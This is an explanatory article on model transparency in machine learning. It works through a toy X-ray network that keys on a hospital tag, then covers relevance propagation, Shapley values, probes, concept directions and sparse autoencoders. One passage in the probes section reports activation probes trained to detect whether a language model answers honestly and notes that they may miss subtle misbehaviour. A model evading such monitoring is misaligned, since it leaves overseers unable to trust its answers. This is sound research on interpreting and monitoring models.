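# Model transparency: using what a trained model has learned for validation, discovery and transfer

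## What it means for a model to reveal what it has learned

Model transparency is the degree to which people can find out which patterns a trained machine-learning model has learned and how it uses them. It belongs to a field called interpretable machine learning or explainable artificial intelligence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications, dates the surge of interest in the field to 2017. By then, neural networks, whose workings nobody can read off directly, had become the usual tool for many hard tasks. People want to see a model's patterns mainly to check the model for undesired behaviour (validation), to learn something new about the world (discovery), and to reuse the model on a new task (transfer).

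### What training does and what a test leaves out

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, the most common arrangement, a training program receives many examples, each an input paired with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs come close to those answers. The parameters come to capture whatever regularities in the examples reduce the error, without anyone specifying how to get from, say, an X-ray to a diagnosis. A learned pattern is a regularity that the trained model has picked up from its data and can use to produce its output.

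Developers then measure accuracy on test data, examples that they held back from training. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that they typically create the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random. Testing on such a split shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a quirk of the whole collection, because both sets share the quirk. A later version of the essay describes a photo collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball and still score well on the test photos. Colour is a confounder here, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the data without being a reason for it.

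An invented medical case makes the arithmetic plain. Take 100 patients, 50 of them sick. One hospital receives most of the serious cases and prints a small tag on its X-rays, so the tag appears on the films of 45 sick patients and 5 healthy ones. A shadow on the lung shows in 40 sick patients and 10 healthy ones. A small network receives two inputs, shadow and tag, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and computes

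h1 = max(0, shadow + tag)

h2 = max(0, 2 × tag − shadow)

score = h1 + h2

The network outputs "sick" for any score above 2. The numbers h1 and h2 are its activations, the values it computes in an inner layer for a given input. Only four kinds of patient are possible, so a short table covers everything the network can do.

| Shadow | Tag | h1 | h2 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | healthy |
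| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | healthy |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | sick |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | sick |

The network's output follows the tag in every row, so it is right about the 45 sick patients with a tag and the 45 healthy patients without one, or 90%. A rule based only on the shadow would be right about 40 sick and 40 healthy patients, or 80%. Relying on the tag therefore scores higher on this data, although the tag is a worse reason for a diagnosis, and we would expect the same ranking on a random test set from the same hospitals.

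Suppose the network is used in a region where half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones carry the tag. It gets 25 of the 50 sick patients and 25 of the 50 healthy patients right, which is no better than chance. The shadow rule is still right 80% of the time. This kind of difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

Getting right answers by relying on a confounder is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recount that Hans got about 90 percent of his answers from the questioner's reactions. Their modern example is a winning entry in PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition contest, which recognised horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse pictures. The organisers and contestants overlooked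 the watermark for years.

Two models can also be equally accurate while following different patterns. Had the shadow shown in 45 sick and 5 healthy patients, a tag rule and a shadow rule would both have scored 90%, and a hospital could not have told from accuracy alone which rule its model used. Researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong test scores. Which pattern a model follows then depends partly on accidents of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents how differently such models can behave once in use, with examples from medical imaging, language processing, genomics and risk prediction from health records. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained several models under a constraint that forced each to compute a different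 function. They found predictive features that ordinary training had ignored, and distilled them into one model that did better on data distributed differently from the training data.

A developer with films from the second region would see the drop to 50% by testing alone, without inspecting the model. Inspection is useful when nobody has those films, or when nobody has thought to test for tags. Samek and Müller add that a single image can be enough to show that a model is focusing on the wrong thing, whereas a performance test needs a large dataset.

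### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three things people may mean by model transparency. *Simulatability* applies to the whole model and means that a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. *Decomposability* applies to the parts and means that a person can put into words what each input, parameter and calculation means. For example, one node of a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. Lipton's example is that mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data, while deep networks have no such proof.

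The X-ray network is simulatable, since anyone can work through it with a pencil. It is only partly decomposable, because its inputs mean something to a radiologist but h2, which is twice the tag minus the shadow, does not. As for algorithmic transparency, we can't tell from the finished formula whether another training run would have produced the same one. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three properties as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Even this toy network fits that scheme badly, which is a reason to keep the three separate, as Lipton does.

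A model's type does not determine how transparent it is. Lipton argues that a linear model with a great many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The individual weights of a linear model can also mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by Lipton's three senses of transparency and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, though it acknowledges that interpretability remains an ill-defined concept.

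A network with millions of parameters or more is too large to simulate with pencil and paper, so people mostly rely on explanations made after training, which the literature calls post-hoc. These include verbal justifications, pictures of what excites some part of a network, similar cases from the training data, and attributions, which divide an output into shares credited to parts of the input. Much of the appeal of post-hoc methods is that they leave the model's accuracy unchanged, but their explanations can be plausible and wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second explained them, having learned to imitate what human players had said about their own play. Nothing in that training tied the explanations to how the first model chose its actions. In the X-ray case, a patient with both a shadow and a tag might receive the explanation "shadow on the lung".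 A doctor would accept this false explanation, even though the model outputs "sick" with or without the shadow. A post-hoc explanation adds to transparency only as far as it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

### The same words in other hands

Research papers, standards and laws use the terms interpretability and explainability inconsistently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues equate interpretability with transparency and treat it as a passive property of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to an observer. They treat explainability as active, meaning the details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear to a particular audience. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses interpretability for a model's inner workings and explainability for the link between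 those workings and existing knowledge in a scientific field. The US standards institute NIST nearly reverses these definitions in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), where explainability concerns a model's mechanisms and interpretability concerns what an output means in its context of use.

The meaning of "transparency" has shifted the most. NIST defines it as the extent to which information about a system, from its training data to who decided on deployment, is available to the people who deal with it. An ISO standard (2025) similarly treats the transparency of AI systems as a list of information elements for stakeholders. European law comes closer to Lipton's meaning, since *Recital 72* of the AI Act calls for high-risk systems to be designed so that the organisations deploying them can understand how they work. Disclosing information about a model does not require understanding what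 it has learned, so the makers of the X-ray network could publish its data sources, test accuracy and intended use and still not know about the tag. An ISO/IEC technical specification on the subject (2025) notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts explainability as the umbrella term. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI*, also find no final consensus on what transparency covers.

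### Where the three aims come from

Lipton observes that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. People want interpretability when the score that training improves differs from what they care about. Lipton's survey of the literature identifies five reasons for wanting it: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making.

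Trust and fairness are reasons to validate a model. An employer needs a hiring model to be lawful as well as accurate, and an accuracy figure does not show why the model rejected an applicant. Causality and informativeness are reasons to use models for discovery, since researchers study the associations a model has recorded in the hope of finding hypotheses worth testing. Samek and Müller, who discuss both uses at more length, argue that explanations expose Clever Hans predictors, which give correct answers for the wrong reasons. They also argue that in the sciences the pattern behind a prediction is often more valuable than the prediction, since it may point to an unknown link between a gene and a disease. They suggest that explanations could help to improve or shrink a model, but in 2019 they left most of the details to future work.

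The third aim is transfer, but "transferability" has changed its meaning. Lipton uses it to mean that a model keeps working when conditions change, and cites a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add a second meaning, that someone who understands the relations inside a model can more easily reuse that knowledge on another problem. In their survey, reusing a model or improving its performance is the second most common reason for wanting explainability, after extracting information. Their table of goals lists 50 papers under transferability, nine under trustworthiness and seven under causality. These counts are of researchers' stated motives, so they show that many hoped transparency would help with reuse, but not whether it did. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also warn that a transferable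 model need not be explainable.

### Four claims about a pattern

"The model has learned X" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. In the X-ray case, there is a definite answer for each.

| Claim | Tag | Shadow | Which aim needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern is present in the activations | yes | yes | transfer |
| The model uses it | yes | not for its decisions | validation |
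| It holds in new data | no | yes | discovery, transfer |
| It reflects a cause | no, only a referral habit | yes, the disease produces the shadow | discovery, when people mean to act on the result |

The gap between presence and use is the easiest to overlook. In the four rows of the earlier table, h1 − h2/2 equals 0, 1, 0 and 1.5. It exceeds 0.5 exactly when there is a shadow, so anyone who can read the two activations can detect the shadow without error. An inspector who stopped there would report that the network had learned to find lung shadows, and would approve a model that bases its decisions on a sticker. Whether the model uses the shadow also depends on which output is examined. Among untagged patients, the shadow raises the score from 0 to 1, but it never changes a decision.

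Validation therefore needs the second claim, evidence about what drives the output. It also needs a judgement about whether the pattern is acceptable, which inspecting the model cannot supply. A shift like the one in the example makes the tag unacceptable because it stops working. A hiring model that relied on race would be unacceptable even if it continued to predict past hiring decisions accurately in every new dataset.

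For discovery, the model is mainly a source of suggestions. If a researcher misread the network and by luck hit on a regularity that held up in new patients, the regularity would still be real, but the researcher would not have found it through transparency. Discovery requires the third claim, and also the fourth if anyone plans to intervene. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state that a model finds only correlations in its data, so causal evidence has to come from outside it. The direction of causation also matters. Because the disease causes the shadow, the shadow is useful for diagnosis, but treating it would be useless. Gambhir and colleagues add a further requirement, at least for physics: a finding also has to connect with existing knowledge, or it remains "a contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements".

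Transfer can succeed if the network merely contains a pattern that holds in the new setting. If doctors in the second region keep h1 and h2 and refit only the last step to their patients, the new step can be h1 − h2/2 with a threshold of 0.5, which raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. The doctors need not know what either number stands for, which illustrates the survey's warning. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) takes the success of such reuse as a sign that networks learn general and reliable patterns, since purely spurious ones would not carry over to other tasks. This reasoning shows only that some of the patterns are reliable. The refitted network still contains the tag, which anyone can read by checking whether h2 is above zero. If the tag is predictive in a later user's data, retraining the last step could make the network rely on it again.

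## Tracing a prediction back to its inputs

An attribution divides the credit for an output among parts of the input, such as the pixels of an X-ray, the words of a text or the entries on a loan application. For images, researchers usually display the result as a heatmap, with each pixel coloured by its share. Two methods can divide the same output differently without either being wrong, as the small X-ray network from the previous section shows. For a patient with both a shadow and a tag, the network's inner values are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, and its score is 3.

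### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed working backwards from the output. A program runs the network as usual and records every activation. It then treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it down one layer at a time, splitting each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them put in. If unit i has activation a(i) and a connection of weight w(i,k) to unit k, it puts in a(i) × w(i,k), and its share of k's relevance is

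R(i from k) = R(k) × a(i) × w(i,k) / (the sum of a(j) × w(j,k) over all units j that feed k)

A unit's relevance is the sum of what it gets from all the units above it. The fractions for each k add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and equals the score. This is called the conservation property. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of such methods, compares it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. Conservation holds exactly when the units add no constant terms, as in the X-ray network.

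The score of 3 is the sum of h1, which is 2, and h2, which is 1, so h1 gets a relevance of 2 and h2 gets 1. The shadow and the tag each contribute 1 to h1, so each gets a relevance of 1 from it. The tag contributes 2 to h2 and the shadow contributes −1, so the tag gets a relevance of 2 from h2 and the shadow gets −1.

| | From h1 | From h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tag | 1 | 2 | 3 |

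The shadow gets zero because its two effects on the score cancel. With both units active, the score is (shadow + tag) + (2 × tag − shadow), which equals 3 × tag, so making the shadow slightly fainter wouldn't change it. More generally, the review proves that in any network made of max(0, …) units without constant terms, the basic rule gives each input its value times the slope of the output with respect to that input.

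Relevance can be divided in more than one way and still be conserved. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and later researchers have added rules for particular kinds of layer. One common variant, LRP-γ, multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, which makes the result more robust in the lower layers of image networks. With γ = 1, h2 passes 4/3 to the tag and −1/3 to the shadow, and the totals become 7/3 and 2/3, which still add up to 3. A relevance-propagation heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it.

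### Shapley values

The second method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide what a group earns fairly among its members, when each member's contribution depends on who else has already joined. His answer was to let the members join one by one, note how much each adds on joining, and average over all possible orders. For a model, the members are the M input features:

φ(i) = (1/M!) × the sum over all orders of [v(features before i, together with i) − v(features before i)]

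Here v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. For now, an absent feature is set to 0. The X-ray network then outputs 0 with neither feature, 1 with the shadow alone, 3 with the tag alone and 3 with both.

| Order of joining | Shadow adds | Tag adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, then tag | 1 | 2 |
| Tag, then shadow | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never changes anything gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Much of the method's appeal comes from this proof. But the proof takes v as given, so someone still has to decide what a model does when a feature is "absent".

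Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, made the calculation practical by sampling some of these subsets and fitting a simple additive formula to the results. Versions that use gradients scale much further. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes them as handling hundreds of millions of points in a simulated flow of air or water.

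Integrated gradients, a third method, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. The share of feature i is its average slope times (x(i) − x′(i)). The shares add up to the difference between the two outputs, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) note in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. If the reference is an X-ray with neither feature, both units of our network are active along the whole line, so the shadow gets 0 and the tag gets 3, as with relevance propagation.

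### Why the answers differ

Relevance propagation gives the shadow 0 and Shapley values give it 0.5, and both are right. The 0 describes how the network computes this patient's score, with both units switched on. The 0.5 comes from comparing the patient with an X-ray that has neither feature and averaging over the orders in which the two features can be added. Only the order that adds the shadow before the tag contributes to the 0.5, so it reflects how the network treats a different patient, one with a shadow and no tag.

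That other patient has a score of 1. Since 2 × 0 − 1 is negative, h2 is 0 and has no relevance to pass on, so the shadow gets the full 1 from h1. Shapley values also give the shadow the full 1, because the tag is absent both in this patient and in the reference. The shadow therefore gets no credit in the first patient and all of it in the second, because h2 is active in the first, where it cancels the shadow's contribution, and inactive in the second. A linear model has no units that switch on or off. The review shows that when such a model also has no constant term, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Shapley values measured from zero all give each feature its weight times its value.

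The answer also depends on which output people explain. If v is the final decision, 1 for "sick" and 0 for "healthy", the Shapley value of the shadow falls from 0.5 to 0, because the shadow never moves a score across the threshold of 2. In the review's example, a photograph shows a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles counted in favour of "passenger car" when the researchers explained its raw score, but the locomotive counted against it when they explained the odds of "passenger car" against all other classes.

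### True to the model or true to the data

Zero is often a poor substitute for a missing value, since no patient has a blood pressure of 0. SHAP therefore averages the output over values that the missing features take in the data. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which of two ways to do this is right. The *marginal* or interventional version draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features. The *conditional* or observational version draws them only from cases that match the known features.

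Suppose a model's score is 3 × tag, and half of all patients have the tag. The inputs also include an exact copy of the tag that the model never uses. The average score is 1.5 and a tagged patient scores 3, so the difference to divide among the inputs is 1.5.

| Features known | Average score, marginal | Average score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tag | 3 | 3 |
| Copy | 1.5 | 3 |
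| Both | 3 | 3 |
| **Credit to the tag** | **1.5** | **0.75** |
| **Credit to the copy** | **0** | **0.75** |

The two versions differ only in the row for the copy. If the copy is present, the tag must be too, so the conditional average rises to 3. The marginal version changes the two features independently, so the presence of the copy alone does not change the average score.

Janzing and colleagues use such an example to argue that the conditional version is wrong. Explaining a model, they say, means asking what would happen to its output if someone changed its inputs. The inputs cause the output, however the real properties they stand for affect one another, and an input the model ignores has no effect on it. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditional averages and used marginal ones only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal averages correct, and they warned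 against "improving" SHAP by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

The objection to the marginal version is that it gives the model impossible cases, such as a patient with the tag but without its exact copy. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, the model's output for combinations absent from its training data has little practical relevance, and the resulting shares can mislead when features are strongly dependent.

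Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on the purpose. They first reproduced the unused-copy problem on real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the health-survey records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use.

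They then tried both versions on two tasks. The first used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the other ranking did. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is the change produced by setting it to its average, so no other ranking could have done better. The test also changes only the numbers fed into the model. If an applicant really earned more, several other entries on the form might change as well.

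For the second task, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to keep one of a group of correlated features and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones, because conditional values spread credit over correlated genes. An Elastic Net, a linear model that also spreads weight over correlated features, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional values took six hours of preparation.

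The marginal version is usually better for validation. An inspector wants to know what drives the output, and in the example only the tag does. Crediting the copy would lead the inspector to investigate an input whose removal changes nothing. Chen and colleagues note one exception. If a bank has removed a protected attribute such as race from its model, conditional values for that attribute can show that other features stand in for it, although a simple check of correlations may show the same thing.

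For discovery, the conditional version is usually better, because the researcher cares about the data, not this particular model. Another training run might have used the copy and ignored the tag. Equal credit keeps both on the list for further testing, though it doesn't show which one is the cause. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) addresses this by allowing only orders in which known causes come before their effects. If the copy derives from the tag, only the order "tag, then copy" remains, and the tag gets the full 1.5 even with conditional averages. But the researcher has to supply the causal order, which is often unknown in discovery.

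Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) works only with the marginal one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) largely agrees with Chen and colleagues, preferring the conditional version for identifying which features carry information in the data. It also provides confidence intervals for a conditional measure of importance, which existing software lacked.

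The choice of Shapley version may affect users' confidence more than their decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version made the reviewers reliably more accurate than seeing no explanation. With the conditional version, the odds of a reviewer reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times as high as with no explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times as high. The marginal version had no clear effect on either. These results are a reason to be cautious about showing conditional values to people who decide individual cases.

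### Transformers and large models

The basic rule of relevance propagation assumes fixed weights between units. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also contain attention layers, which multiply activations by other activations, and normalisation layers, which rescale them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of the method for transformers had rules for attention but skipped the blocks between the attention layers. In 2024 Achtibat and others published AttnLRP, a set of rules for the whole architecture, and much recent work builds on it. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) runs AttnLRP as a single backward pass that multiplies each input by a modified gradient. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports that relevance propagation on image networks takes roughly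 three times as long as a single forward pass. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses relevance scores while a model is running to reduce false statements by models that take in images as well as text.

Relevance propagation used to need new rules for new architectures. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead attaches rules to the elementary operations that software combines to build any network. These rules covered 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, speech and text, including a Llama 3.2 language model and Mamba, which is not a transformer. This coverage shows that the method runs on these models, but not that it assigns the right share of a prediction to each input. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) provides some evidence of accuracy. Researchers masked genes in order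 of their attributed importance and observed the effect on three models of cell data. On all three, relevance propagation identified influential genes better than the other methods they tried.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they generate answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Attributing the final answer directly to the question misses any influence that passed through the intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) attributes each generated token to both the prompt and the earlier tokens, then follows the chains of influence back to the prompt. On two question-answering datasets, this method was more faithful than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead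 traces an output to a language model's internal components, covering all of them in one forward and one backward pass.

Impossible inputs are a problem here too, since deleting words from a sentence can leave text unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The shares must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and the model's training must have prepared it for inputs changed in that way. Developers can meet the second condition only while building the model, so an inspector who receives a finished one may be unable to meet it.

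### What a heatmap leaves out

An attribution concerns one case and may give little information about others. The X-ray network and the simpler rule "score = 3 × tag" give the same score to the patient with a shadow and a tag, and relevance propagation assigns 0 to the shadow and 3 to the tag in both models. Yet an untagged patient with a shadow scores 1 on the network and 0 on the simpler rule. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a general version of this for tabular data. They count an explanation as informative if it narrows down the predictions a model could make elsewhere more than the prediction alone does. By this test, SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. Simple gradients are not informative for differentiable functions in general, but they are if the slope and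 curvature are small. The same problem remains with any finite number of explanations.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a model relies on a spurious feature. They recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. For the X-ray network, four runs are enough to answer every question. The theorems concern what an explanation can guarantee when nothing else is known about the model, so a heatmap centred on a hospital's tag would still be a good reason to investigate.

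Explanations of single cases nevertheless dominate in medical imaging. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of explaining a whole model, which requires relating all its predictions to each other. One compromise is to compute heatmaps for a whole dataset and group similar ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) classes this as a mixture of explaining single cases and explaining the whole model.

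A heatmap also shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered. Heatmaps for other birds nearly always highlight the head or upper body too. In a model that estimates people's ages, the heatmaps for three faces all centre on the eyes. Closer analysis pointed to large irises for the child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult, and wrinkles for the person over 60.

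Achtibat and colleagues separate such properties by running relevance propagation through one inner unit, or group of units, at a time. In the X-ray network, the shadow gets 1 from the pass through h1 alone and −1 from the pass through h2 alone, whereas an ordinary heatmap would leave it blank. For each unit, they also collect the images in which it was most relevant, so that people can judge what it responds to. For the flicker, a dotted texture on the body mattered more than anything on the head. They describe the names they gave the units, such as "red spot" and "black eyes", as subjective readings of those images.

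## Finding the concepts a model holds in its inner layers

Running relevance propagation through one inner unit at a time works best if single units stand for things people can name. But in the X-ray network, h1 and h2 each mix the shadow with the tag. Large networks mix concepts in a similar way, so researchers mostly look for combinations of units instead.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that reads a property from another model's activations. To build one, an analyst needs labelled examples, such as X-rays that a radiologist has marked for lung shadows. The analyst runs the network on every example, records the activations in one layer, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from them. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. For the X-ray network, it is enough to compare (2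 × h1 − h2) / 3 with a threshold of one half.

| Patient | h1 | h2 | (2 × h1 − h2) / 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shadow only | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Tag only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Shadow and tag | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The probe is right in all four cases, but its accuracy doesn't show that the score can stay the same when the reading changes. Removing the shadow from a tagged patient's film changes the reading from 1 to 0 and leaves the score at 3.

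A language model computes activations for every token, so the analyst also has to choose which tokens to read. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. Other probes average over the tokens or learn which ones matter.

Labelled examples are often scarcest for the behaviour that developers most want to detect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive cases and found that adding many ordinary cases helped. The five best spam probes gained 0.045 in AUROC on average when the training data included 1,750 normal emails rather than equal numbers of normal and spam emails. On a test of whether a language model was answering honestly, the gain was 0.055. It nearly disappeared once there were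 50 or more positive cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and success there doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch subtle misbehaviour.

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. One trained only on untagged patients can learn to detect the shadow from h1 alone, in which case it will report a shadow in every patient with a tag. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a related failure in layers that represent more concepts than they have units. A linear probe on such a layer can work on the combinations of concepts in its training data but fail badly on a new combination of the same concepts.

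### Concept directions

The weights of a linear probe also define a direction in the layer's activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such directions to ask whether a model's output depends on a concept. An analyst collects pictures of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures, and fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of the two sets. The vector at right angles to the boundary, called its normal, is the concept direction v. The sensitivity of an output to the concept is

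sensitivity = (gradient of the output with respect to the activations) · v

or how fast the output rises as the activations move along v. The final result is the TCAV score, the share of pictures in a class (zebras, say) for which the sensitivity is positive. Even two random sets of pictures yield some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard a concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In widely used image networks, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

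Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that a classifier's weights can be the wrong direction for this purpose. Suppose a concept adds 1 to unit A, while the exposure of the film adds the same random amount to units A and B. The best classifier for the concept computes A − B, which cancels the exposure, so its weights are (1, −1). If the model's score is A + B, its gradient is (1, 1), and the sensitivity, which is the dot product of the two, is 0. Yet the concept raises the score by 1. The mismatch arises because the classifier uses B to cancel noise, although the concept doesn't affect B.

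Pahde and colleagues instead compute, for each unit, how its activation a varies with the concept label t:

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For a yes-or-no label, the covariance-based direction points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. The exposure averages out, so v is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 1, the correct value. Tests on real networks used images with artificial concepts inserted, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, so that the true direction was known. The covariance-based direction was closer to it than classifier weights were in every layer examined. Another test used three networks trained on synthetic birds whose species depended on a single body part. Covariance-based directions gave a perfect sensitivity score on all three networks, while classifier weights did so on only one. Classifier weights were still better for detecting whether a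 concept was present in an image.

Neither calculation corrects for the wrong examples. If all four kinds of X-ray patient are equally common, the averages and the widest-margin separator both give the direction (2, −1). The gradient of the model's score is (1, 1), so the sensitivity is 2 − 1 = 1 for everyone and the TCAV score is 100%, although the shadow doesn't change the model's score for a tagged patient. With tagged patients alone, both calculations give (1, −1) and a sensitivity of 0, which is correct for them. If every example with a shadow also has a tag and the others have neither, the direction is (2, 1) and the sensitivity is 3, the same as for the tag by itself.

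*ICON decomposition* (2026) identifies this last problem as a general one, in which a concept's score includes the contribution of any concept correlated with it. It adds that small changes to the examples can shift scores substantially. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) cites earlier findings that the direction for one concept also changes with the layer and even with the concept's position in the image. A sensitivity score from one layer and one set of examples is therefore weak evidence.

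### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept directions both start from a concept that someone has chosen. A sparse autoencoder needs only a large collection of activations. It rests on the idea that a whole body of text involves a great many concepts, while any one passage involves few. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out a common design. For an activation vector x,

z = the K largest entries of W_enc × (x − b_pre) + b_enc, with all others and any negative ones set to 0

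x̂ = W_dec × z + b_dec

loss = the squared distance between x̂ and x

The encoder turns x into feature values z. There can be far more features than units in the layer, but only K features can be active at once. The decoder multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction and adds the results. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b until the reconstruction x̂ is close to x. An older design adds a penalty to the loss for the total size of the feature values instead of fixing K.

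The loss doesn't require the features to make sense to people, and they start without names. Usually a program collects the texts where a feature's value is highest and asks a language model what they have in common. To check the answer, a model marks which other texts contain the proposed concept, and the program compares the marks with the feature's values. One example from Peng and colleagues is a feature that responds to Byzantine art, riots in Constantinople, and French and Spanish phrases about the Eastern Roman Empire.

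An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss the concept the analyst cares about. For example, an autoencoder for the X-ray network with K = 1 and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), reconstructs all four patients perfectly, but its features mean "shadow without tag", "tag without shadow" and "both". An analyst who looked only at the films that activate (1, 0) would label that feature "lung shadow". If the feature was then inactive for a patient with both a shadow and a tag, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the network no longer represented the shadow.

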